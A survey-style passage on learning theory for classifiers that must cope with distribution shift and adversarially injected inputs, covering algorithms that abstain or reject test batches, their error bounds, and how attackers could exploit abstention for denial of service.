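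Reliable learning is still hard for halfspaces, the rules that divide inputs with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. In *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) avoided this difficulty by assuming that the training data follow a well-behaved distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction. For a fixed error target, the running time of their algorithm for halfspaces grows only polynomially with the number of features. The attacker can still submit any input, but training data made up of real photographs or emails don't follow a bell curve. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) presents another algorithm that fits a classifier first and then filters the test inputs.

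Other researchers let the learner reject the whole test set if it seems to come from a different source than the training data. Klivans and colleagues proved that, without assumptions about the data, an efficient method for doing this yields one for judging inputs one by one, and vice versa. Rejecting whole test sets is therefore hard for halfspaces too, though it sounds easier. They also showed that the learner can avoid this difficulty if, before seeing the test set, it can ask for the labels of inputs it chooses.

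*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives the first efficient algorithms of this kind for broad classes of problems where the output is a number instead of a label, including simple neural networks. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) deals with classes that contain no perfect rule. Earlier guarantees allowed three times the best rule's error even when the test data hadn't changed, so a best possible error of 5% could become 15%. Stavropoulos proposes a stricter standard that implies the usual guarantee for unchanged data, so meeting it is computationally at least as hard as ordinary learning without a perfect rule.

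### Inputs that arrive one at a time

Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) dropped the batch requirement in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*. Inputs arrive one at a time, and the attacker may insert any number of their own among the ordinary ones. The learner responds to each one by answering or abstaining, and then finds out the right answer.

Without abstention, an attacker can defeat even the simplest classes in this setting. One example is the class of rules that answer 1 above some cut-off between 0 and 1, which has a VC dimension of only 1. The attacker sends 0.5 and declares the learner's answer wrong, then repeats this with the midpoint of the range where the cut-off can still lie. Some cut-off always fits the labels declared so far, so the learner can be wrong every time.

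A learner that can abstain can make few mistakes and few needless abstentions if it knows the distribution of ordinary inputs. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) improved the 2023 bound from order $d^2 \log T$ to order $d \log T$, where $T$ is the number of inputs. By its formula, a learner of intervals that receives a million inputs makes at most 96 mistakes and, on average, no more than two needless abstentions. This holds even if the attacker adapts to everything the learner does.

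Not knowing the distribution makes a large difference. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, proved that the total of mistakes and needless abstentions must then reach order $\sqrt{T}$ for some classes with a VC dimension of 1. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first method that works for every class with a finite VC dimension, with a total of order $T^{3/4}$. By November 2026, Blanchard and colleagues had reduced this to the best possible order, $\sqrt{dT}$. For a million inputs and a VC dimension of 1, the bound drops from about 32,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

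These last two results assume an attacker who fixes all their inputs in advance. Similar bounds against an attacker who adapts exist only for classes with extra structure, such as halfspaces. The learner also has to receive correct labels, at least for the inputs it answers, but a bank that accepts a deepfake usually won't find out before the next customer arrives. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), a thesis, allows randomly wrong labels, but only for cut-off rules and a known distribution. It also corrects some of the 2023 arguments.

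### Forcing a system to abstain

An attacker who can't get a wrong answer may settle for no answer. Goldwasser and colleagues limit abstentions on the test inputs only as follows:

$$\text{abstentions on test inputs} \le \text{needless abstentions} + \text{share of inputs replaced}$$

If the attacker replaces 3,000 of the 10,000 inputs in the earlier calculation for intervals, the system may abstain on about 3,760. At most about 760 of those are inputs the attacker didn't replace, so the theorem protects most honest users from abstentions, but it doesn't protect whoever has to handle them. A person who spends one minute on each would need about 63 hours to check the batch, and honest users whose inputs are in it would wait in the same queue.

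The limit for honest users is also an average. In the example without positive training points, an attacker could have sent 2.4 and 2.6 on purpose, and the system would have abstained on any honest input between them. An attacker could aim such abstentions at one person or a small group and stay within the limit. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that uneven abstention can do harm even without an attacker. For example, they advise against using their method to classify gender from photographs if the training data contain too few dark-skinned faces.

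Rejecting whole batches makes denial of service even easier. Goel, Shetty and colleagues point out that earlier tests could reject an entire test set because of a tiny shift, so a few strange inputs might have stopped the service for everyone. Their own tests tolerate a shift about as large as the permitted error, but an attacker who can replace a larger share of the inputs can still get the batch rejected.

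The sequential model does not penalize abstaining on an attacker's input. This suits the example Blanchard and colleagues give, a computer that guesses which way a program will branch so that it can start work early. If the computer abstains, it waits for the answer, as it would have done without guessing.

Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs suits a self-driving car less well than a phone, whose owner only has to type a passcode. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues suggest that a car should hand control to the driver when it encounters unfamiliar signs. Someone could then put up strange signs along a road and make every such car hand over control at the same spot, and a driver who isn't paying attention may not take over in time.
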